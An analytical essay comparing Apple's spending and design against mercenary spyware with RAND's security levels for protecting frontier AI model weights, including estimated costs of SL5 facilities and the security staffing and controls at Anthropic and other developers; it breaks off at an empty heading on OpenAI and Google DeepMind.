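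The security spending that Apple discloses is small. When it raised its rewards for reported flaws in late 2025, Apple said it had paid outside researchers more than $35 million since 2020. It also mentioned a 2022 grant of $10 million for groups that investigate spyware. Together these equal about 0.1% of what Apple spent on research in its 2026 financial year alone.

In May 2026 Calif, a small security company, guessed that Apple had spent five years and "probably billions of dollars" on a single protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement. Calif showed no calculation. At $300,000 per engineer-year, $2 billion would pay for about 1,300 engineers working full time for five years, which seems a lot for one feature. But the protection also takes up chip area and memory. Assuming the extra hardware costs $1 per phone and Apple sells 200 million such phones a year, that adds $200 million a year.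 A total in the billions is therefore possible, but a few hundred million dollars is about as plausible. A large number also made Calif's own work look more impressive, because it had just found a way around the protection.

### Raising the price of each attack

Apple's main concern is mercenary spyware, which private companies develop and sell mostly to governments. Apple says the only attacks it sees on the iPhone's operating system itself come from this spyware. An attacker normally needs an exploit chain, a series of exploits that each get past one of the phone's barriers. Apple says these chains cost millions of dollars to develop and that attackers use them against very few people. It gives no source for the cost, and it has an interest in making attacks on its phones sound expensive.

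A chain fails if any one of its links fails, so Apple can make an attacker's investment much less valuable without finding every flaw. This work is meant to protect Apple's products rather than the company itself, and its stated aim is to make chains more expensive to develop and maintain. Suppose a chain costs $3 million and works long enough to use against 30 people, or $100,000 per person. If a new protection doubles the development cost and halves the number of people the attacker can reach before the chain stops working, the cost per person rises to $400,000.

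### Lockdown Mode

Apple announced Lockdown Mode in July 2022 as "an extreme, optional level of security" for the few users with reason to worry about spyware (Fortune, 2022). According to Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode*, it blocks most message attachments other than images and turns off link previews. It also restricts some web technologies and blocks FaceTime calls from anyone the user has not called in the past 30 days (Adorno, 2026, *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*).

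Each of these features runs code that handles data from strangers. If the phone never runs that code, an attacker cannot exploit its flaws, including those Apple hasn't discovered. Switching a feature off is much easier than making it safe, so Lockdown Mode probably cost Apple far less than Memory Integrity Enforcement. The main drawback is inconvenience to users, and Apple recommends the mode only to people who think a sophisticated attacker may target them.

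### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It is on by default and stops attacks that use memory-safety flaws. A memory-safety flaw is a mistake that lets a program read or write outside the right block of memory, or keep using a block after giving it up. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, known spyware chains against iPhones, Windows and Android all rely on flaws of this kind.

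The protection gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the chip lets a program use a block only if the program's request carries the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a request that runs past the end of one block into the next fails. The phone changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so requests with the old tag fail too. The operating system can shut the program down after a mismatch. The crash leaves a record, so a failed attack may also expose the attacker's zero-day.

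Checking memory tags takes time and chip area, so Apple uses tags mainly for small blocks of memory and protects larger blocks with software that keeps different types of data apart. The checks cover the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 processes.

Apple says the work took "half a decade". The chip designer Arm published a tagging scheme in 2019, but Apple considered it too weak for defence and worked with Arm on a stronger version, which came out in 2022. From 2020 to 2025 Apple's own offensive researchers attacked the design, first on paper and later on prototype chips. They tried to rebuild real spyware chains to work on protected phones, but could not rebuild any. This is a demanding test, because the researchers knew the design better than any outsider could. However, Apple chose the chains and reported the result itself. It also acknowledges that some flaws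 survive, such as those confined to a single block, but calls them extremely rare.

Some phones had memory tagging before Apple introduced its version. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) notes that GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system popular on Google's Pixel phones, already had a similar protection. Google had also offered tagging to at-risk users who opted in. Apple argues that its version is harder to get around, but the fact that every buyer of a new iPhone gets it probably matters more for the cost of attacks.

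### What the bounties reveal about cost

In November 2025 Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million, for an exploit chain that can do what mercenary spyware does without the user tapping anything. Bonuses for getting past Lockdown Mode or finding flaws in test versions of its software can raise the payment to more than $5 million. Most researchers receive far less. Apple has paid $35 million to more than 800 people, an average of about $44,000.

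A bounty is what Apple is willing to pay for an exploit chain. A spyware company that wants the same chain from an independent researcher has to offer something comparable, so the bounty gives a floor for the market price of the best chains. The floor is rough because some researchers would never sell to a spyware company and others may not want to deal with Apple.

Developing an exploit chain could cost much more or much less than the bounty. Like Google, Apple pays only for results, so researchers bear the cost of ideas that fail. A state agency that develops chains with its own staff does not pay the market price. The bounty is also no guide to what Apple spends on its own engineers. Apple's announcement mentions several awards of $500,000 and none larger, although the maximum had been $1 million. Perhaps nobody had brought Apple a complete chain of the most valuable kind, or those who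 had one could sell it for more elsewhere.

Even $5 million is little for a large state. At that price, $2 billion a year, the lowest estimate of American offensive spending, would buy 400 chains, and $100 million, the lowest estimate for North Korea, would buy 20. If Apple made chains ten times as expensive, the American budget would still buy 40 and the North Korean budget two. Higher prices can exclude small buyers, such as a police force or a poor country's intelligence service. They also give a large state a reason to save its best chains for its most important targets, but they will not stop it from attacking those targets.

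### Have attackers got into protected phones?

In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) reported that the Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, had seen the mode block Pegasus and Predator spyware. According to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*, Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, the head of Amnesty International's security lab, had seen no evidence of a successful attack either. Schneier on Security's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* (2026) describes a case where the mode apparently kept the FBI out of a journalist's phone.

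Amnesty's statement matters most, because its investigators examine victims' phones and have no reason to protect Apple's reputation. But they can report only what they find, and some iPhone spyware deletes crash records that might reveal it. Attackers may also avoid phones in Lockdown Mode. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a set of iPhone exploits that stops running when it detects Lockdown Mode. Its developers may have known that it would fail, or thought such users were too likely to notice an attack. In both cases the user is safe from that tool, but this does not prove that Lockdown Mode would stop every attack.

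Calif has since raised some doubt by posting a video on 3 November 2026 of an iPhone 18 Pro that it had jailbroken, or freed from Apple's software restrictions, while Lockdown Mode was on. According to MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026), the jailbreak remained after the phone installed a newer version of iOS. The user in the video accepts a file, so the attack shown needed the victim's help. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) found no technical details from Calif and no response from Apple by 8 November, and cited a warning that someone could have prepared the phone before filming. Calif's other work makes a fake unlikely, but a demonstration by researchers does not contradict Apple's statement, which covers only mercenary spyware.

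Researchers at Calif publicly bypassed Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement on a Mac less than eight months after its release. They found the necessary flaws on 25 April 2026 and had a working exploit by 1 May, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Three people working for a week would cost about $17,000 if each earned $300,000 a year. That figure excludes the cost of the AI, the researchers' years of training, and Calif's earlier research on memory tagging. The exploit also works only for someone who can already run programs on the Mac, so it is one link in a chain of exploits, and a spyware company needs a complete chain that can break into a phone remotely. Still, if experts can replace one of the hardest links in a week, Apple's protection adds less to the price of an attack than Apple's own tests suggested.

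Calif next targeted the iPhone. In October 2026 it showed the first jailbreak that survives a restart on current Apple hardware since iOS 9, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). The phone was again an iPhone 18 Pro, which presumably has Memory Integrity Enforcement. Calif has not made the cost of the work public.

### The attack tools of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, researchers described three sets of iPhone exploits that attackers had used. The Coruna report covers one, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) covers another. The security company Sekoia reported the third, which was used in a campaign that infected phones through hacked or copied websites.

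| Exploits | Reported users | iPhone software affected | Had Apple already fixed the flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coruna | A surveillance company's customer, suspected Russian spies, then criminals in China | iOS 13 to 17.2.1 | Yes, by the time of the 2025 attacks that Google saw |
| DarkSword | Several surveillance companies and suspected state groups | iOS 18.4 to 18.7 | Not all, when Google first saw it in November 2025 |
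| Website campaign | Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, with moderate to high confidence | iOS 16.7 and 18.5 | Yes, according to Sekoia, though a later check could not confirm one fix for iOS 16.7 |

All three target software older than iOS 26, which came with the iPhone 17, so none tests Memory Integrity Enforcement. They show that attackers can do a lot with old exploits. The SVR, which had read the email of Microsoft's senior staff, apparently had a use for flaws that Apple had fixed months or years earlier. Sekoia thinks the SVR may have gotten the exploits from someone else. They probably cost much less than a new zero-day chain.

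The Coruna exploit kit shows how the price of an attack can fall with age. It contains 23 exploits in five complete chains, which would have cost $10 million to develop at $2 million per chain. Yet by the end of 2025 criminals were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit changed hands, but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits. DarkSword also spread, with targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine, and researchers found another variant in October 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones*). Apple has therefore probably raised the cost of attacking its newest phones, while attacks on older ones have become cheap enough for criminals.

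Attackers still find new flaws. In September 2026 Apple fixed a zero-day that it linked to an "extremely sophisticated attack" (Kovacs, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, 2026). That autumn it warned users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware (TechSpot, *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware*, 2026). These warnings suggest that higher costs had not yet made attackers much more selective, although Apple may simply be detecting more attacks. A warning means that someone targeted the user, not necessarily that the attack succeeded.

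### One design for over two billion devices

Apple has more than 2.35 billion active devices, and phones of the same model with the same software are practically identical. A $1 billion design change works out at about 43 cents per device and raises costs for every attacker, from a small spyware company to the NSA. But one unfixed flaw exposes every phone running the same software. An attacker can also buy an iPhone and practise on it in private, whereas someone probing Microsoft's cloud has to use Microsoft's servers and may leave traces there.

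Fixes also reach phones more slowly than they reach cloud services. Microsoft shut Storm-0558 out of customers' mailboxes by disabling a single key, without customers having to do anything. Apple can release a fix to everyone on the same day, but each phone stays exposed until it installs the update. According to heise's *Apple*, Apple began sending warnings in March 2026 to phones still running iOS 13 through iOS 17. iOS 18 had replaced iOS 17 about a year and a half earlier.

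Memory Integrity Enforcement is spreading even more slowly, because the tags require a new chip. If 250 million devices had it a year after launch, they would make up about 11% of the total. Apple has promised a thousand iPhone 17s to civil-society groups for people at risk of spyware. Other people with older phones will have to buy a new one to get the full protection. Until then, they depend on updates and, if they can tolerate its restrictions, Lockdown Mode.

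## RAND's billion-dollar attacker and the cost of stopping it

A state may be willing to spend far more on a single attempt to copy a frontier AI developer's model weights than on an exploit chain for Apple devices. The weights are one set of files, while an exploit chain bought for a few million dollars gets a state into only some of the more than two billion devices Apple has to protect. RAND put a figure on an attempt to copy model weights in 2024, and much of the later work on AI security builds on it.

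### Five attackers and five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) studied what it would take to stop thieves from copying a frontier model. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From the interviews and published cases, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal the weights. These include bribing staff, tricking them out of their passwords, tampering with equipment before delivery, and picking up the signals that running computers give off. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

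The RAND team then sorted operations into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each one.

| Category | People and time | Maximum budget for the operation | Typical attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | SL2 |
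| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal group, or an insider with less money but existing access | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Leading state agency on a standard operation | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | SL5 |

RAND defines an OC5 operation as roughly comparable to, or less capable than, 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion for that operation. Their expertise in hacking, recruiting spies and physical break-ins is "years ahead of the (public) state of the art". They also have infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades, and state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026),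 uses the same definition.

Even SL5, the highest level, offers no guarantee. It requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most OC5 operations, whereas an SL4 system can "likely" stop most OC4 operations.

### What the billion dollars stands for

The $1 billion is a planning threshold and does not come from the accounts of any known operation. Nevo and colleagues consulted experts to choose the five categories, which are points along a continuous scale. Their evidence for the size of state operations consists mainly of national totals, such as the Pentagon's cyber budget and the 175,000 Chinese hackers implied by Christopher Wray's remark. These totals do not measure what a state spends on one target. Public cases also help little, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

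The $1 billion figure is at least consistent with the rest of the definition. If "years" means four years, 1,000 people would do 4,000 person-years of work, and $1 billion would pay $250,000 per person-year. A skilled engineer costs an American employer about that much, so salaries would use up most of the budget. At the $50,000 a year assumed earlier for a Chinese hacker, the same team would cost $200 million, leaving $800 million for tools, bribes and equipment.

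Spread over four years, the operation would cost $250 million a year, or 3% to 25% of China's estimated offensive spending and 2.5% to 12.5% of America's. Either state could therefore afford a few such operations at once, which fits RAND's description of OC5 as the "handful" of operations that a state cares about most. This cost excludes what the state has already spent on infrastructure and access.

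RAND's figures for OC4 operations can be used to check the national estimates. RAND says the leading states can carry out more than 100 of these operations a year. At the maximum size of $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion and require 10,000 people. That would use up the lowest estimate of China's annual spending, leaving nothing for OC5 operations. So either the typical OC4 operation costs well under $10 million or the lowest estimate for China is too low.

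### How much more an OC5 attacker can do

The experts also estimated how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 methods. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus whatever defence the method was designed to beat. An OC3 attacker had a better than 80% chance with two of the methods, an OC4 attacker with nine, and an OC5 attacker with 20. The 20 include all five human intelligence methods, among them bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

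The scores for "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside world, matter most for the design of defences. An OC4 attacker had an estimated 20% to 40% chance of getting digital access to one, and an OC5 attacker 60% to 80%, so disconnecting the computers is not enough. The scores are rough averages of widely differing opinions, and they measure the chance that a method brings the attacker closer to the weights, not the chance of a completed theft.

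The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, and about what SL1 and SL2 should contain. They disagreed most about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company can protect its weights with fairly ordinary precautions if the first group is right, but would get very little from spending on SL5 if the second is.

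Experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Limits on how fast data can leave the system were just as controversial. Some experts called them extremely useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to normal work. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk and that companies should adopt "confidential computing", which protects data inside the chip while the chip is working on it.

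### What SL5 requires

SL5 includes every measure from the four lower levels. A model's weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. Guards supervise everyone who enters, and staff with sensitive access receive personal protection. The company develops its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source. Engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical service.

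Large model weights are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in under half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second link. If hardware limited the link to one megabit per second, copying them would take about 185 days, even if the thief used the link's full capacity. But the same limit would cap the model's output at about 20,000 words a second, enough for a research team but far too little for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

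The SL5 measures also include eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. If an attacker had an 80% chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be 41% with four layers and 17% with eight. The 80% is invented, and the calculation holds only if the layers are independent. One administrator who controls several layers, or one faulty chip used in all of them, would remove much of the benefit.

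RAND (2024) judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". A commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, and the RAND team did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The team wanted developers to keep the weights in special hardware that would release only the model's answers, much as existing devices protect encryption keys. The team had deliberately excluded measures that needed new research, so the main obstacle was engineering. They thought the work might take about five years and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

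### From a list of measures to a building

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and security specialists, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The goal is for developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

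In their design, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and running only software that the company has tested and signed. The surrounding rooms normally have no windows, and shielding stops electromagnetic signals from escaping. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Large amounts of data have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites. The authors speculate that a company might still be able to do so by moving drives between sites once a day.

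Parts of the design depend on technology that does not yet exist. Some of the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips relies on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who controls that processor may be able to get around it. Commercial chip makers do not design for physical attacks. No one has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has altered to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues still require companies to screen incoming data, but they acknowledge that the best available methods are not good enough.

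RAND has since become more optimistic, but only about data centers that run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents an SL5 design for them and concludes that companies could build it today with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which physically restrict data to flowing in one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. The drawbacks are limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the buildings for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. The 2024 judgement therefore looks out of date for these uses, but it probably still holds for training new models and for ordinary commercial services.

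A secure building also does little to protect what researchers know. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A thief who learns those methods can train a comparable model with less effort. The methods appear in code, documents and conversations. Someone can give away an important one in a few sentences, so a limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of two terabytes by half a year would not delay the theft of that method.

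### Setting $30 billion against the building boom

The clearest public estimate of the cost, though rough, comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report. It puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions", without a breakdown. The proposal calls for a national programme to develop the technology over two to three years. The government would start with small pilot sites that only run models, then build the full-scale facilities with private partners. The government would own these facilities, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

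The table compares an example figure of $30 billion with four companies' capital spending plans for 2026, which Fortune reported in October.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | $30 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 14% |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 15% |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 18% |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 21% |
| All four | Up to $740 billion | 4% |

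Any of the four could pay for this, especially over several years. Spread over three years, it would cost Alphabet $10 billion a year, or about 5% of its 2026 plan. The comparison is less reassuring for Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power from larger companies.

The $30 billion figure probably overstates the price of security, because it seems to include buildings and perhaps chips that a developer would need anyway. If security accounted for a fifth of it, the extra cost would be $6 billion, less than 1% of the four companies' planned spending. That share is only an assumption, and it could be larger for a building designed around isolation.

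However, construction costs leave out the cost of working more slowly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million. At the same rate, a site ten times as large would lose more than $5 billion, nearly as much as the assumed security bill. Researchers would also get less done if they had to wait for approval to run each program near the weights.

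These indirect costs help explain why companies that could afford SL5 have not implemented it. Nevo argues that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft, because much of the harm would be to national security. A developer also risks losing its lead if it invests heavily in security and its rivals do not. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* makes the same argument and proposes that the government help data centre builders with energy and permits only if they meet security requirements. This help would compensate a company for some of the delay.

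### What money does not buy

A company can pay for background checks and interviews, but it cannot grant a government security clearance or search secret files for an applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service. The SL5 draft proposes five levels of private vetting instead, which Thiergart and colleagues call the strongest approximation a private employer can manage. They are unsure whether it is strong enough. Employment law may also limit what a company can ask, although Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent for exceptions.

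Government methods such as security clearances would probably make an insider attack harder, but the agencies that use them still suffer such attacks. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he copied the NSA's files. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, notes that foreign hackers also frequently break into even high-security government systems.

Companies also cannot buy all the intelligence they need about attackers. Security firms sell reports on hacking groups, but only a government can tap a foreign agency's communications and learn what it plans to steal. The government also needs information from companies. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not report a significant breach in 2023 to the authorities because it judged that the intruder was acting alone. An intelligence agency might have known of a foreign connection that OpenAI could not see.

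States have legal powers that companies lack. A government can protect its hackers from arrest, while an American company cannot legally hack back. This difference also limits how companies can test their defences. They can hire professional intruders, but commercial testers cannot reproduce the methods of the best state attackers, so Nevo wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to run tests using their own zero-days and physical break-ins.

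Trusted suppliers are scarce, however much a company is willing to pay. AI data centres depend on some components made in China, where the state could tamper with them before delivery. A large customer can pay a chip maker for better protection, but it has to ask while the chip is still being designed, and the work takes years. Apple, which designs its own chips, took about five years to develop its memory protection.

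Time may be the hardest of these to obtain. More money can speed up construction, but not necessarily the design of a new chip or the gradual replacement of old software, as Google's 13 years of work on its internal network showed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. Models would then be most valuable to a thief before they were fully protected.

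### Government help in late 2026

The US government has so far helped mostly with standards and advice. In the summer of 2026 NIST, the federal standards agency, released a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security sites, but its recommendations are basic. A NIST workshop programme also included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). Developers can use such documents to plan, but the documents don't provide clearances or intelligence.

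No federal agency has overall responsibility for protecting data centres. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) attributes this to the industry's lack of formal status as critical infrastructure. That status would give one agency the job of studying threats and leading the response to an attack. ARI (2026) has called for the whole AI sector to receive it. Companies would then know which agency to call, but the agency would still need the staff and authority to help.

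A 2026 executive order gives the NSA a larger role, mainly in testing AI models. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the agencies develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before release. This may help the NSA and the developers learn to work together, but it does not in itself protect the weights. If the government received its own copy, it would have to guard that too.

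Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways the United States could improve developers' security. Mandatory standards with government inspections offered the best protection against states, at the highest cost to industry. Voluntary cooperation, including shared intelligence and access to government vetting and penetration tests, imposed no burden but offered the least security. American policy in late 2026 is closest to the voluntary approach, and many of its most useful elements are still proposals.

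The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes voluntary cooperation harder. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation two to one in September, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a California court found a parallel designation under another law unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

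The dispute is about Anthropic as a supplier to the military, so it need not stop an agency from warning the company of an attack. But much of the help that SL5 requires would come from the NSA and Cyber Command, which are part of the Defense Department. Officials there may be reluctant to share secrets with a company that their own department calls a risk. Anthropic also has reason to hesitate before letting military hackers test its systems during a lawsuit. Other developers may conclude that relying on the government for protection will make its demands harder to refuse.

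Some of this help could come through other channels. Nevo suggests that the Defense Department or the Energy Department, which already guards nuclear weapons laboratories, could lead construction of SL5 facilities. Specialists have also stayed in contact outside government. The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. They can share general expertise, but the former official can no longer authorise a clearance or release current intelligence.

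## Security resources at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

None of the three developers appears to publish a security budget. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, because it has disclosed what share of its staff work on security and described its controls in some detail.

### Staff numbers

In May 2024 Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees worked on "security-adjacent areas", and that it expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. A year later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) put the share in security and security-adjacent roles at 5.2%, just within the 5% to 10% that the company's security standard anticipated. The number of security staff may well have risen, because Anthropic was growing fast, but unless the definition changed, the rest of the company grew faster.

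Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If 5.2% of them work on security, the team has about 276 people, and if 8% do, it has about 424.

Anthropic's stock market listing will bring a little more disclosure. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Its annual reports to the SEC will have to include a cybersecurity section, Item 1C, but neither that section nor Form S-1 requires a company to disclose its security budget.

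OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure for the share of its staff who work on security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had hired more security staff, moved some of its technology to computers with no outside connection and installed fingerprint scanners at some rooms. It had also begun blocking internet connections unless someone had approved them.

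Google DeepMind does not publish a separate security headcount, and such a figure would be less informative than one for Anthropic or OpenAI. Google's central teams run the login systems, networks and server chips that DeepMind's researchers use, so most of the people who protect its model weights probably work elsewhere in Google.

### An estimate of spending

Anthropic's security staff probably cost between $140 million and $530 million a year. The low figure is based on 5.2% of employees working in security at $500,000 each, and the high figure on 10% at $1 million each. Both costs per person are assumptions. They are well above the $300,000 used for Microsoft because AI developers pay unusually well, partly in shares. The estimate leaves out equipment, software and outside testers.

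A second estimate multiplies revenue by an assumed share spent on security. The low share is about 0.7%, based on Microsoft's 2020 security spending of $1 billion out of $143 billion in revenue. The high share is 5.2%, the share of Anthropic's staff who work in security, on the assumption that security takes the same share of revenue as of staff.

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). About half of it, $16.8 billion, came in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion. The latest figure used here for OpenAI is from January 2026, when its finance chief said that annualised revenue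 had passed $20 billion in 2025.

| Developer | Basis of the estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security staff × cost per person | $140 million | $530 million |
| Anthropic | $50 billion of revenue × 0.7% to 5.2% | $350 million | $2.6 billion |
| OpenAI | $20 billion of revenue × 0.7% to 5.2% | $140 million | $1.0 billion |

Google DeepMind is missing from the table because Alphabet doesn't report revenue for it. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, and 0.7% of that would be $2.8 billion. Most of that money would protect other parts of Alphabet, such as Gmail, advertising and the cloud business.

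The estimate based on staff is better for Anthropic. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier, and no company can expand a security team that fast. Anthropic also spends most of its money on computing power, so security probably takes a much smaller share of revenue than of staff. The two ranges overlap between $350 million and $530 million, but the true figure could easily be lower. OpenAI's range has the same weakness, and its revenue has presumably grown since.

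At these levels, Anthropic's whole security staff would cost about as much as one or two OC5 operations at $250 million a year each. The attackers could spend their whole budget on stealing the model weights, while Anthropic's staff also have to protect customers' data, offices and everything else.

Anthropic could afford far more. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion at the time of the filing. The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the company has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure. The example figure of $30 billion for full-scale SL5 facilities would be about 3% of that commitment.

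Other companies' spending also protects Anthropic's models. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. Models served from those companies' data centres benefit from their security teams, which are much larger than Anthropic's. But hosting models there also gives an attacker more places to look for the weights. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval by more than one person, but it has to rely on them to apply these.

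### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic introduced its strictest published set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore added filters to block dangerous answers and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

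The most unusual control is Anthropic's limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. As a hypothetical example, if the weights take up two terabytes and the systems normally send out 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who copied the weights in an hour would cause an obvious spike in traffic. A thief who took only 10 gigabytes a day would need 200 days, during which the security team might notice other signs of the theft. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until it was very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had already taken over much of its network. Setting the limits also made staff find out what data was leaving and why, which helped them recognise unusual traffic.

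Anthropic also requires a second person's approval each time an employee requests access to the weights. The employee has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore cannot reach the weights without also deceiving a second person or taking over their account.

Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff computers. This stops employees from accidentally installing most malicious software, though the company claims only that it blocks "less sophisticated malware". An attacker with a zero-day in an approved program might get around it. Some code changes now need extra reviews, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically so that others can verify who made them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help review routine changes, partly so that the extra checks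 don't slow its engineers.

Anthropic listed the attackers these controls were and were not meant to stop:

| Meant to stop | Not meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Activists, criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted methods | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and zero-days |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

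The controls may still hinder the attackers in the right-hand column. For example, a spy on the staff would need a colleague's approval to reach the weights. But Anthropic did not claim that the controls would stop a state that chose to target the company, the threat that matters most in comparisons with offensive budgets.

The exclusion of employees with access was new. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders in the same month that it put the standard into effect. It argued that the main danger was many people getting unguarded answers about weapons, which was more likely to happen through a way around the filters than through theft of the model. Since few employees were capable of stealing the model, the company argued, they added little to that risk.

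This reasoning is plausible for amateurs who want help with a weapon. It does not apply to a state that wants the weights for its own research or hacking, because it may need only one employee with access.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts frontier developers in general at about SL3, which RAND intends as protection against criminal groups and insiders. It says Anthropic has some measures from SL4, including the restriction on programs. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but with network software, whereas SL4 requires limits built into hardware. The post reports some evidence of similar steps at OpenAI, where less detail is public.

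### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

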